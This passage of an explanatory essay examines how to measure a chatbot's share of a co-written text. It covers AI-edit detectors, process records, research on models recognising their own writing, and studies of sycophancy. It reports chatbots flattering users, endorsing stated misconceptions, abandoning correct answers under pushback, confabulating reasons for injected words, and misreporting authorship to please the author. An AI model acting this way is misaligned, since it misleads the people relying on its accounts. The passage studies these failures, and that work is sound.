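Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their limit applies to the worst case, and that estimates can be accurate on average when people's working habits are stable. Suppose 100 authors have transcripts like the one above, and 95 of them wrote their own drafts. An estimate of 70% is right for those 95 and wrong by 70 points for the other five, so the average error is 3.5 points. An estimate of 35% would halve the worst error but be wrong by 35 points for everyone.

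The limit also matters less to an author who is merely curious. The author knows where the draft came from, so the chatbot only has to report what it changed.

For everyone else, the reply depends on knowing how common each history is. The 95% figure would need a source, and it would have to apply to the people whose texts are being examined. It could also change once the estimates have consequences. If a teacher accepts a chatbot's figure as proof, students who generate a draft with one chatbot have a reason to paste it into another and ask that one for the estimate. And even if the estimates are very accurate on average, nobody can tell from them which five authors copied their drafts.

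The text itself may help tell the histories apart. Amin and colleagues accept that software can sometimes detect machine-written text when it differs from human writing, so strong signs of machine writing in a pasted draft would make the second history more likely. Other researchers have tried to learn more from the finished text by measuring how original its content is or estimating how heavily an AI edited it.

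### Content that a model wouldn't have produced by itself

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Value Over Language Model*, object that Xie and colleagues' score compares the person's input with no input at all, when even the laziest user has to tell the chatbot what to write. Their method, VOLM, compares a text with what a model would write from the task description alone, which for a news article is the headline.

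A model first extracts a list of facts from the article and writes a new article from them. The method then measures how surprising the new article is to a model given only the headline, and does the same for an article the model wrote from the headline alone. It removes facts step by step until the rewritten human article is no longer significantly more surprising than the one written from the headline. The score is the fraction of facts removed by that point.

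VOLM scores only rewritten versions of a text, so the original wording has less influence. This is useful for an author who supplied the content and let a chatbot phrase it. The median score was 0.7 for 100 human news articles and zero for articles the model wrote from the same headlines. Sharma and colleagues also had the model rebuild the human articles from bullet points, or translate them into German or Korean and back. On average, these versions still scored like the human originals.

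VOLM didn't completely remove the influence of style. Articles by a different model scored above zero, and so did some articles rewritten by a paraphrasing tool, although no person had added any information. Stricter rules for extracting facts narrowed the gap between the paraphrased and original model articles by 72%. The score for a single text may also depend on technical choices. Two ways of choosing which facts to remove ranked the human articles in only loosely similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.27 (1 would be an identical order).

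A high score means that the content is unusual for a particular model, not that the author contributed a large share of the ideas. A student who independently thinks of a common argument may score close to zero. Sharma and colleagues found lower scores for school essays than for news, and they think this is because students use fewer little-known facts. Conversely, an author could ask another chatbot to search for obscure facts and get a high score for them. Random codes might well raise the score too, since no model could guess them from a headline.

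### Detectors that grade AI editing

Labeling a text "human" or "AI" is of little use when both contributed to it. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) built a detector that estimates how much an AI changed a text. Three of the four researchers work at Pangram Labs, which makes the Pangram detector.

The researchers started with human texts from before 2022 and had language models edit them using 303 different instructions. They calculated how far each edited text was from its original and trained the detector to predict that distance from the edited text alone. The detector therefore needs both versions during training, but only the final one in use.

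Thai and colleagues state that EditLens aims to predict how much an AI changed a text, not to attribute authorship. They argue that each word can be assigned to a person or an AI when a person writes one paragraph and a chatbot writes the next, but that this makes no sense for a paraphrase. Even if the chatbot replaces every word, each sentence still expresses the person's idea.

In one test, detectors had to sort texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated. The table gives their F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100. A score falls when a detector misses texts in a class or wrongly puts other texts into it.

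| Detector | Average of the three classes | AI-edited texts only |
|---|---|---|
| EditLens | 90.4 | 86.8 |
| GPTZero | 72.7 | 50.9 |
| Pangram | 69.5 | 43.2 |

EditLens sorted 90.2% of the texts correctly. Its average F1 fell to 86.6 on emails, which weren't in its training data, and to 85.0 on texts from a model whose output wasn't in that data either.

*MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) analyzes individual words. Its detector estimates the proportion of words that an AI edited and how strongly it changed them, then multiplies the two. In the ten-sentence example, the chatbot introduced 30% of the words. The 20 words of the added sentence get the maximum strength of 1. If the 40 replacement words have an average strength of 0.4, the average for all 60 is 0.6 and the overall score is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. An editor who read that score as the chatbot's share of the words would greatly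 underestimate it.

MixDetect scores a randomly chosen edited word higher than a randomly chosen unedited word about 88% of the time. It is much less reliable at estimating how strongly the AI changed a word, and those estimates had a correlation of only 0.38 with the correct values.

At sorting texts into three classes, MixDetect had an average F1 of 91.6, compared with 88.1 for a smaller version of EditLens that Bao and colleagues also tested. On emails, MixDetect fell to 86.5 and the smaller EditLens to 67.4, so an editor can't assume that a detector's published error rate applies to a different kind of text.

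Both detectors passed some demanding checks. When people revised their own essays, for instance, MixDetect's average score stayed at about 0.01, while AI-edited versions of the same essays averaged 0.59. But a person who rewrites a chatbot's draft can't rely on getting credit for it. When experts edited a set of AI texts, the EditLens score fell for 89% of them, while MixDetect's fell for only 67% or 70%, depending on how Bao and colleagues had trained it.

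Light editing may be hard to detect for the more basic reason that an edited text isn't simply a weaker version of a generated one. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared human, AI-generated and AI-edited texts on 14 measures of style. Generated texts had a more varied vocabulary and a more even spread of word frequencies than human texts. Edited texts had only a slightly more varied vocabulary than human texts, and their word frequencies were less even. A detector trained on fully generated text may therefore miss edited text. The measures separated edited texts from generated ones quite well, but were much worse at separating them from human ones.

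Some detectors report broad categories instead of a score. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) distinguishes human-written text, low and high AI involvement, and fully AI-generated text. A category avoids false precision, but researchers have to choose the threshold between low and high.

Even a perfect detector of this kind would estimate the combined effect of every AI tool on the wording, so an author couldn't use it to separate the chatbot's edits from a grammar checker's. Like any judgement based on style, it also couldn't establish causal share or idea share. Bao and colleagues describe such estimates as supporting evidence and warn against using them as the only basis for serious decisions about a person.

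### What a process record adds

Amin and colleagues conclude that claims about who contributed what to a particular text need evidence of how the text was made. They recommend interaction logs that can be authenticated, revision histories, and content credentials, which are signed data attached to a file that record its origin and later changes.

Such evidence rules out some of the possible histories. Suppose that, in the ten-sentence example, the author's word processor recorded the author typing 100 words of the 140-word draft and pasting in the other 40. If the typed words are the author's own, the author's share of the final text is between 50% and 70%, depending on where the pasted words came from. An estimate of 60% would then be off by at most 10 points. Without the record, even the best possible estimate could be off by 35 points.

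That calculation assumes that people compose what they type, but they may be copying it from another screen. A detailed log may show signs of composing, such as false starts and long pauses mid-sentence. These signs make copying less likely but don't rule it out, and someone who knows what an examiner looks for can fake them.

A log of keystrokes also can't show where the ideas came from. Kim and colleagues describe an imaginary student who typed every word after an AI had proposed the thesis. That student's log would look like the log of someone who had worked alone. A transcript of the conversation with the AI would show the AI's part, but only if the student handed it over.

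For this reason, process records are better evidence that a chatbot contributed than that it didn't. If a transcript shows the chatbot writing a paragraph that is also in the final text, the chatbot's share can't be zero. If a folder has no such transcript, the author may never have used a chatbot, or may have used one somewhere else. Zach's saved versions were unusually informative because they covered every handoff, and because he wanted to find out Claude's share and had no obvious reason to hide it.

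### Eleven drafts that didn't settle the matter

In *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* (November 2026), the publishing commentator Jane Friedman described a case in which a record of the writing process failed to convince people. A publisher ran an author's manuscript through Pangram and suspected that she had used AI. The author presented eleven drafts, character notes and plot plans, but her agent dropped her anyway.

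The agent's decision doesn't show that the author used AI, and Friedman stresses that many details of the case may never become public. She points out that writers who use AI can also have genuine notes and a long series of drafts. They can give a chatbot all their notes and an unfinished manuscript, then work with it through many conversations to repair the plot or improve the ending. Drafts would be strong evidence of human work if, as many people imagine, an author using AI just typed one prompt and received a finished novel. Friedman adds that notes and drafts help writers get better results from AI, so having plenty of them is no sign that an author worked alone.

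The eleven drafts illustrate Amin and colleagues' argument, since they could have been produced with or without a chatbot. How much they help depends on what happened in the ten intervals between them, when the author, an editor or a chatbot could have made the changes. A chapter that improved gradually through small corrections would fit human revision somewhat better than one that appeared complete from one file to the next, but a patient author could also have asked a chatbot for small corrections.

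Friedman also mentions a novelist whose publisher dropped him after finding what it took to be evidence of AI use in early versions of his manuscript. She suggests that having the drafts may have hurt his case. If so, "little to nothing" is too strong a judgment of drafts in general, because they can be evidence against an author even when they can't clear one.

Friedman doubts that writers should make a special effort to keep records they wouldn't otherwise have. Her reasoning is persuasive for saved drafts. A continuous edit history could show more because it would cover the ten intervals, but it would record only what happened inside the document. If an author discussed the plot with a chatbot on a phone and then typed the chapter from memory, the edit history would not include that conversation.

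## The view that a model can recognise its own writing

*Self-recognition* is a model's ability to tell text it generated from text by people or other models. On this view, a model may be able to do this from the finished text alone, without drafts or a transcript, because it might recognise its own habits of vocabulary, rhythm and structure.

A model doesn't need to remember producing a text to recognise it as its own. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of language models' cognitive abilities, compares this to how people can tell a picture they painted long ago from a Van Gogh. People may also remember painting the picture, but a model has only statistical regularities in the words to go on. In the benchmark's test, a model continues the first 128 characters of a text, then sees its continuation next to the human original and has to identify which one it wrote.

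Self-recognition would be most useful in a new conversation that contains only the final text. It might also reveal that a "first draft" the user pasted in came from an earlier session with the same chatbot, which the current transcript wouldn't show.

### Early tests on news summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then received two summaries of the same article, its own and one by a person or another model, and had to pick its own. GPT-4 picked correctly 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All three models did best when a person had written the other summary, and Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from human ones.

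The order of the summaries also affected the answers. When the researchers swapped them, GPT-4 reversed its answer 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%, averaged over questions about authorship and quality. The researchers therefore asked every question in both orders and averaged the results, which an author asking once in a chat wouldn't do.

An author also usually has one text rather than a pair. All three models did worse when they were shown a single summary, and only GPT-4 could still tell the sources apart with more than trivial success. But GPT-4 leaned strongly against labelling any summary as its own, including those it had written, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 leaned towards doing so.

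GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 became much better at recognising their own summaries after the researchers trained them on summaries of 500 articles, together with the correct answers. Both then picked their own summary from a pair more than 90% of the time. So the summaries do contain clues, and a model can learn to use them from labelled examples.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, tested whether a small chat model could recognise its own writing. At first it seemed surprisingly good at this, but its texts were often longer than the alternatives, and it was using length as a clue. When the researchers cut all the texts to the same length, the model could still distinguish its own writing from human writing, but only barely from the writing of other chat models. It may have been recognising chatbot prose in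 general. That would be enough if the author had worked with only one chatbot, but if several had contributed, the model would also count the others' sentences as its own.

Ackerman and Panickssery also showed the model one text at a time, from four collections. It scored 57%, 61%, 52% and 66% against human writing, though the 52% could easily have been luck. The base model, which is the version before developers train it further to act as a chat assistant, scored about 50% on every collection in the same test. The researchers conclude that the chat model probably learned its own style during the further training, when it was exposed to its own outputs.

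Even these modest scores overstate how well the model would do in a chat, because they are based on comparing probabilities, not on counting correct answers. Ackerman and Panickssery counted a success whenever the model gave "yes" a higher probability after its own text than after the human text. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 4% for its own texts and 2% for human texts would get a perfect score, even though it would almost always answer "no" in a chat.

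Ackerman and Panickssery then examined the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it reads and writes. A consistent pattern in activations can correspond to a concept, and they found one that went with correct judgements of authorship. When they added enough of this pattern to the activations, the model claimed every text in the test as its own, whoever had written it, and when they subtracted the pattern, the model denied writing any of them. Adding the pattern only while the model was reading a text also made it more likely to claim that text.

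The experiment is good evidence that the model has some internal representation of having written something. It also shows that this representation can easily be wrong, since the researchers changed the model's answer without changing the text or its origin.

### Claiming too much and denying everything

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They had ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4, write stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Every model then read all 2,000 texts and answered whether it had written each one.

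Only 100 of the 1,000 texts at each length are a model's own, so a model that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time. The ten models averaged 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, and none beat 90%. The drop is surprising, because a longer text should contain more clues to its author.

Accuracy alone can be misleading in this test. The table shows four hypothetical ways of answering. As before, F1 penalises both missed texts and false claims.

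| Way of answering | Own texts claimed (of 100) | Others' texts claimed (of 900) | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" every time | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| "Yes" every time | 100 | 900 | 10% | 18 |
| "Yes" to a random half | 50 | 450 | 50% | 17 |
| Genuine but imperfect recognition | 80 | 180 | 80% | 44 |

The hypothetical model that can recognise its own writing has an accuracy of 80%, lower than the one that recognises nothing, so a result below 90% doesn't prove that a model lacks this ability. But none of the ten real models reached an F1 of 30, and a model could get 18 just by claiming every text as its own.

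The averages fell below 90% because models claimed texts they had not written. A model that missed all 100 of its own texts but made no other mistakes would still score 90%, so it can score lower only by making more wrong claims than right ones. On average, models made 79 more wrong claims than right ones at the shorter length and 177 more at the longer one.

That average combines two opposite biases. GPT-5, Grok and the models from DeepSeek and Qwen almost never claimed to have written a text, so their accuracy was respectable even though they missed nearly everything they had written. GPT-5's explanation for one answer was that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, claimed nearly half of the texts. The lowest accuracy of any model on the long texts was 11.4%, which means that model made at least 786 false claims out of a possible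 900.

An author who asks such a chatbot how much of a finished text it wrote may therefore learn which bias the chatbot has but little about the text. A chatbot that identifies almost nothing as its own will tend to give a low share for a text it largely wrote, while one that identifies half of what it reads as its own will tend to count other people's writing in its share.

Bai and colleagues also gave the models a list of all ten candidates and asked which one had written each text. They were right 10 to 11% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Only four or five of the ten ever named themselves. On the long texts, the models named a GPT or Claude model in 97.7% of their answers, although those families produced only 40% of the texts.

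The models' explanations suggest why. They often treated GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini as the top models and attributed good writing to them. GPT-5 attributed one text to Claude because it used the construction "not merely X but Y". Gemini had written that text, and the researchers found that Gemini used the phrase "not merely" most in the long texts and Claude used it much less. GPT-5 also sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as the name of a model that didn't exist yet. A model learns about chatbots mostly from text written before it existed, so it may have learned more about its predecessors' reputation than about its own style.

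A preference for good writing could also distort a model's estimate of its own share. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, cites work by Davidson and colleagues in which models asked to find their own answer chose the one they considered best. If a chatbot does the same with an edited text, it will claim the author's best sentences as its own and attribute the clumsy ones to the author.

These results conflict only partly with the earlier ones, because the tests differed. Panickssery and colleagues gave the models the original article and usually two summaries to compare, some of them written by people. Bai and colleagues gave them a single text without its prompt, always written by a chatbot. Telling one chatbot from another is harder than telling a chatbot from a person, and an author often doesn't need to make that distinction. Bai and colleagues describe the earlier evidence as only slightly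 above chance, which is fair for Llama-3-8B's scores on single texts but less fair for GPT-4's 73.5%.

The wording of the question may also have influenced the answers, although telling the models the ten possible candidates made little difference. Bai and colleagues suggest that companies may have deliberately trained their models not to recognise themselves, so that they don't appear self-conscious. If so, a model might recognise more than its answers show. The ten models date from 2025, and newer ones could behave differently. Still, the results fit OpenAI's warning that ChatGPT can't reliably determine whether it wrote a text.

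### What the activations contain and the answer leaves out

A model's activations may contain information that its answers leave out. *Cognitive Surgery* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models, whose activations anyone can inspect. When shown one text at a time and asked whether they had written it, the models were right only 39–49% of the time on average. But when plotted, their activations for their own texts and for other texts formed clearly separate groups.

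Zhou and colleagues think the information gets lost when the model has to turn a rich internal state into a single word. To recover it, they collected activations from a model's own texts and from texts by one other source, and calculated the main directions in which each set varied. For a new text, they measured how strongly its activations pointed in either set of directions:

E(own) = ‖Vₛᵀh‖ and E(other) = ‖Vₒᵀh‖

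Here h is the list of activations at the end of the text, and Vₛ and Vₒ contain the main directions for the model's own texts and for the other texts. If E(own) is larger, the method classifies the text as the model's own. It then edits the activations so that the model gives the matching answer.

Average accuracy rose to between 66% and 88%, depending on the model. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 46% to 99.5% when the alternative was human text, but only from 32% to 66% when the alternative came from a Llama model.

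However, the calculation determines who wrote the text, and the edit changes the model's answer to match, so the corrected "yes" is not really the model's own judgement. The researchers could have left the model's answer alone and printed the result of the calculation.

In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) examined a model's activations instead of asking it whether it wrote a text. They had four small models summarise news articles in one or two sentences. They fed these summaries and the human ones back into the model, averaged its activations over all the tokens, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds apart.

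Given one randomly chosen summary by the model and one by a person, the classifier scored the model's summary higher at least 98.6% of the time, without access to the article or the prompt. The researchers also tested a simpler method, which assumes that a model's own summaries are more predictable to it than human ones. This worked 97–99.7% of the time with the prompt but only 32–52% of the time without it, which is no better than guessing and, for one model, clearly worse.

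The classifier's success is impressive for such short texts. But its results were compared only with human summaries, so it may have learned to recognise machine-written prose in general rather than one model's style.

A signal that a classifier finds in a model's activations also has little bearing on what a chatbot can tell an author, because the signal may have no effect on the model's answer. The classifier needs labelled examples and access to the activations, whereas someone using ChatGPT or Claude sees only the words. A company could run such a classifier on its own model and pass the result to the chatbot, but the chatbot would then be reporting a test result, and an author would want to know the test's error rate.

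Ardoin and colleagues also found a way to strengthen the signal. While a model generates text, they add a fixed random pattern to its activations, which leaves a faint trace in its choice of words. When the same model reads the text later, a second classifier can detect the trace. This classifier could distinguish between texts by two copies of the same model that had different patterns, with an F1 above 99 for the larger models, and it still worked fairly well after a paraphrasing tool rewrote the text. The method is closer to watermarking than to self-recognition, and it works only for text that a company marked when the model produced it.

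### Asking a model whether it meant a word

All these tests measure whether a model can recognise a text by rereading it. In a conversation, though, the model has also processed the text before each of its words and predicted what would come next. If it could access those predictions later, it would have evidence of its own contribution that no outside reader has.

Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) describes an experiment on this question, and Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the details. The researchers showed a Claude model a sentence, such as one about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall, and asked what word it thought of. They filled in a random word, such as "bread", as its reply, then asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The model typically apologised and called it an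 accident.

This could be ordinary reading, since anyone can see that "bread" has nothing to do with a crooked painting. To find out whether the model was using anything beyond the text, the researchers repeated the test but added the pattern of activations that represents "bread" while the model was processing the sentence about the painting, before the reply. The visible conversation stayed the same, but the model now tended to accept "bread" as its own choice. In one case it made up a reason, claiming to have thought of a short story in which the word came up after a line about the painting.

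Lindsey ran the test on 50 random sentence-word pairs, with two controls. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word didn't have the same effect, so a disturbance alone can't explain the result. Adding the pattern for the right word after the reply didn't have the same effect either. The model's answer therefore seems to depend partly on what it had been about to say. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, and weaker in most of the others.

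Lindsey doesn't give an overall success rate for this experiment. The 20% figure that VentureBeat reported comes from a different test, in which the researchers added a concept to the activations and Claude had to notice and name it. Lindsey told VentureBeat that these experiments were "kind of on hard mode", because Claude's training had never included such a task.

His caveats are substantial. The models usually fail at introspection, and he calls the ability highly unreliable. The researchers used only one or a few wordings of each question, and adding patterns to activations creates a situation that never occurs in normal use. The mechanism may also be narrow, perhaps a simple check of whether a word fits an earlier prediction.

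Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, followed this up with open models. First they measured how certain a model is about the next token as it reads a text. The measure is entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and p is the probability that the model gives to each. Entropy is close to zero when the model gives nearly all the probability to one token, and high when it spreads the probability over many tokens.

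Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on those of any other model. The effect was largest in models with about 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and absent in models with about 2 billion. A base model showed no difference, which agrees with Ackerman and Panickssery's finding that recognition appears only after the training that creates a chat model.

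This signal is different from an answer to a question, so the researchers also asked Llama-3.1-70B about its own replies. For example, they asked it to think of a food, but started its reply with the words "Haggis is". After finishing the reply, the model had to say whether someone else had written the beginning. For five topics where it reliably noticed, it gave the correct answer a probability of 56–99%.

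They then replaced the model's stored processing of the question with that of a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 1% for four of the topics and to 16% for the fifth. The opposite change made the model report interference that hadn't happened. So the model appears to compare the reply with what it had planned, as Lindsey's experiment suggested.

The comparison didn't use the surprise and entropy signals that the researchers had found earlier. The model seems to make this comparison through a separate mechanism, and only when asked. A model can therefore become more certain while reading its own text and still be wrong about who wrote it.

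None of this would help a model much in estimating what percentage of a text it wrote. In a new conversation, the model no longer has its earlier processing, so it can't compare the text with what it had planned to write. In the original conversation, the transcript already shows which messages the model sent. The experiments also used words that clashed with the model's plan, whereas good edits usually fit their context. If an author replaces one of the model's words with one it might easily have chosen, the check would probably miss the change.

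With the invented short story, the model gave a reason for choosing a word that the researchers had chosen. A chatbot that explains in detail why the third paragraph must be its work could likewise be making up reasons for text it didn't write.

### Why an edited text is harder

Self-recognition researchers usually give a model whole texts by one writer. Panickssery, Ackerman, Bai, Zhou, Ardoin and their colleagues all asked about summaries, continuations, answers or essays written entirely by a person or entirely by a model, and none of them tested a text that a person and a chatbot had edited together. Asvin G. and Lindsey came closest, because a reply that starts with "Haggis is" contains someone else's words followed by the model's own. But they say they don't know how the signals behave when a model's text and other material alternate.

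One difficulty is that a chatbot's style can be obvious over a page but undetectable in a phrase, because a short passage contains less evidence. Suppose that each word of a text is on average 1.05 times as probable if the chatbot wrote it as if the author did, and that every word counts as separate evidence. Over 200 words, the evidence multiplies to about 17,000 to 1 in favour of the chatbot. Over the eight words that the chatbot put into one sentence of the ten-sentence example, it comes to about 1.5 to 1. These figures are only illustrative, because real words aren't independent.

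Ardoin and colleagues' classifier worked on summaries of one or two sentences, but each summary came from a single source. Their method also averages the activations over the whole text, which would blend the author's words with the chatbot's. Using each token's activations individually wouldn't completely separate the two either, because those activations also depend on the earlier tokens. The classifier might respond differently to a sentence by the author if it followed one by the chatbot.

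Mixed sentences cause another problem, because "did you write this?" has no correct yes-or-no answer for them. In the ten-sentence example, a chatbot that identified every sentence containing its words would count 60% of the sentences as its own. If it counted only sentences in which most of the words were its own, the figure would be 10%. Its actual share of the words is 30%, which it couldn't reach by recognising sentences, however accurately.

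Shan and colleagues' comparison suggests that chatbots may also leave fewer traces when they edit than when they write. Detectors that estimate how much AI has edited a text are trained on edited texts, but a chatbot relying on a general impression of its own style has had no such training unless its developer provided it.

The author's instructions can hide the model's style further. Zach gave Claude rules about how he writes, and many authors ask a chatbot to keep their voice. In a similar test, Asvin G. and Lindsey had a model write in one persona, such as a pirate or a scientist, and read the text back in another. Its entropy was higher than when the personas matched, so part of the signal had disappeared. An author creates much the same mismatch by asking for a text in their own voice and then asking about it in an ordinary new chat.

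People who read chatbot prose every day may, in turn, pick up its phrases, and someone who accepts hundreds of a chatbot's edits may start making the same changes unprompted. In the ten-sentence example, the author's 140 words could then be too similar in style to the chatbot's 60 to tell them apart. Some people wrote this way long before chatbots existed, and a chatbot that treats "not merely X but Y" as a sign of machine writing could also mistake their sentences for its own.

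## The view that the answer follows the person asking

When Raei disputed the one item that Claude had credited to itself, Claude immediately withdrew the claim. Raei may have corrected a mistake. A sceptic would say that he wanted the credit, and that Claude's training had made agreement the most likely reply.

Sceptics argue that a chatbot's estimate of its share will lean towards the answer the user prefers, because developers train chatbots partly on human approval and people tend to approve of replies that agree with them. They also assume that someone who asks about authorship usually has a preferred answer.

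If this view is right, having the drafts in the context window isn't enough for an accurate estimate. A chatbot could find all 60 of the words it introduced in the ten-sentence example and still put its share at "maybe 10%" because the author sounded disappointed.

### From approval to agreement

Developers usually start by training a base model to imitate example replies, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model's behaviour based on people's preferences.

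People read two replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the *preference model*, which gives higher scores to the kinds of reply people chose. The chatbot then generates new replies, the preference model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely.

Suppose an author asks how much of the ten-sentence text the chatbot wrote. The chatbot could reply that it introduced 30% of the words, or that the text is essentially the author's, with a little polishing. If raters choose the second reply slightly more often, the preference model will learn to score replies like it more highly. The chatbot will then give more of these flattering replies without anyone telling it to, including in conversations that no rater has seen.

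Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for evidence of each step. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they began with 15,000 pairs of replies from the company's preference data. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or matched the user's beliefs better. The researchers then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices:

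P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ)

Here φᵢ is 1 if reply A has more of feature i than reply B, −1 if it has less, and 0 if they are equal. The weight αᵢ is how much feature i counts, and σ converts the weighted sum into a probability. If the replies don't differ on any feature, the sum is zero and each has a 50% chance.

A single feature changed that chance by at most about six percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Truthfulness also made a reply more popular, so the data favored agreement but didn't favor it over honesty.

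The preference model behind Claude 2 was more biased in some cases. Sharma and colleagues gave it replies to people who had stated a misconception. It preferred a convincing reply that endorsed the misconception to a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that included an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the endorsement 45% of the time. Human raters also usually preferred the explained correction, but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. These raters weren't the people who held the misconceptions, so the test may understate how much people like being agreed with.

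The evidence for the last step, from the scores to the chatbot's behaviour, was mixed. As reinforcement learning progressed, the model gave more biased feedback and repeated more of its users' mistakes. But when the researchers used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, some kinds of sycophancy decreased. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so human preferences can't explain all of its sycophancy.

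The tendency can vary widely between versions of one product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o after widespread complaints that it agreed with users too much. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) notes that users reported it endorsing obviously incorrect claims. OpenAI acknowledged the problem and released a corrective update within weeks. An author who asked for an estimate before and after the update might have received different answers about the same text.

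### Feedback that follows the author's claim

One of Sharma and colleagues' experiments is close to an author's situation, because the user sometimes claimed to have written the text. The researchers asked five chatbots, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems, then repeated each request with one extra sentence. This sentence was "I really like the poem", "I wrote the poem", "I really dislike the poem" or "I did not write the poem", with the noun changed to fit the text. GPT-4 judged whether the new feedback was more positive than the original.

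The chatbots frequently gave the same text more positive feedback when the user liked it or claimed to have written it, and more negative feedback when the user disliked it. An author who wants unbiased feedback would therefore do better not to mention who wrote the text, but that is impossible when the question is about authorship.

Praise is a matter of taste, though, so a chatbot that praises a poem isn't necessarily wrong. In another experiment, the researchers took 15 famous poems that every chatbot could attribute correctly and wrote 300 requests for an analysis, each naming the wrong poet. The chatbots often repeated the wrong name without correcting it. In one example, a chatbot that could identify John Donne as the author of "Song" discussed it as Sylvia Plath's after the user attributed it to her.

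This is good evidence that a user's claim about authorship can override what a model would otherwise answer. However, the users asked for an analysis of the poem, and a chatbot may then let a mistake pass that it would correct if asked directly who wrote the poem. The chatbots in these experiments also date from 2023 or earlier.

### Two behaviours with different origins

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, traced sycophancy through 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished chatbots. They used multiple-choice questions, which let them read the probability a model gave each option. Sometimes they put a claim before the question, such as "I think the answer is B", and sometimes they objected after the model had answered.

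They found that deferring to a claim in the question and giving up an answer after an objection arise at different stages of training. Every base model already deferred to claims, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually right. The researchers made ten such comparisons between each base model and its finished version on each set of questions. In 196 of 200 cases, the comparison came out the same way before and after the later training. A model can therefore learn to go along with a confident claim by predicting human text, without anyone rewarding it for agreement.

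When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models that the researchers could test mostly kept their answers. Each chat version dropped right answers more often than its base model, at every level of certainty. The finished chatbots dropped more than half of their right answers on the questions where they were least certain, and still dropped between 6% and 52% on those where they were most certain.

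Naming an alternative answer had an even larger effect. The chat versions adopted the answer in "I think the answer is X" on 12–52% of questions when the statement came before the question, and on 61–100% when it came after their own answer.

Yao and colleagues think that earlier studies disagreed because they measured different behaviours. Some put an opinion into the question and found sycophancy in base models. Others objected to an answer and found that sycophancy grew with later training. Many also reported only how often answers changed, which depends both on how strongly the user influences the model and on how firmly the model held its answer. Yao and colleagues separate the two:

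gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

The model can adopt the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap in log probability between the two answers. Suppose a chatbot is estimating its share of a text and gives "30%" a probability of 0.6 and "20%" a probability of 0.3. The gap is log 2, or about 0.7, so a push of 1 toward "20%" changes the answer. If the same chatbot gives the right capital of a country a probability of 0.98 and a wrong one 0.01, the gap is about 4.6, so the same push toward the wrong capital doesn't change the answer.

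These results also weaken the sceptic's first premise. The Tülu-3 models gave in most after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies, and the preference training that followed reduced the problem. In the OLMo-2 models, the tendency grew at every stage. So imitation can be enough to teach a model to back down, and training on approval doesn't always make the problem worse. The sceptic can still say that training a model to act as a chatbot makes it give in more.

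Yao and colleagues worked mainly with small models that answered with a single letter and didn't reason first. Claims in the question influenced larger models similarly, but a current chatbot that reasons before it answers could behave quite differently.

Some evidence suggests that the two behaviours also work differently inside a model. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text. In three small chat models, certain early heads carried the user's stated opinion. In one of these models, disabling a few of those heads removed most of the agreement and left the model almost as accurate as before. A bare "Are you sure?" worked through different heads, which suppressed the original answer. "I'd say 10%" and "Are you sure?" may therefore change an estimate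 by different routes, so fixing one problem may not fix the other.

### How often answers change under pushback

A *concession* is a change of answer after pushback that offers no new evidence or argument. Most experiments on pushback count changed answers, which can also include corrections. Pushback sometimes improves a model's accuracy overall, and *Room to Reconsider* (2026) gives a rule for when it does.

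In a widely cited early study from 2023, Laban and colleagues challenged ten models on seven classification tasks. Asking only "are you sure?" changed 46% of the answers on average, as Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) report in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*.

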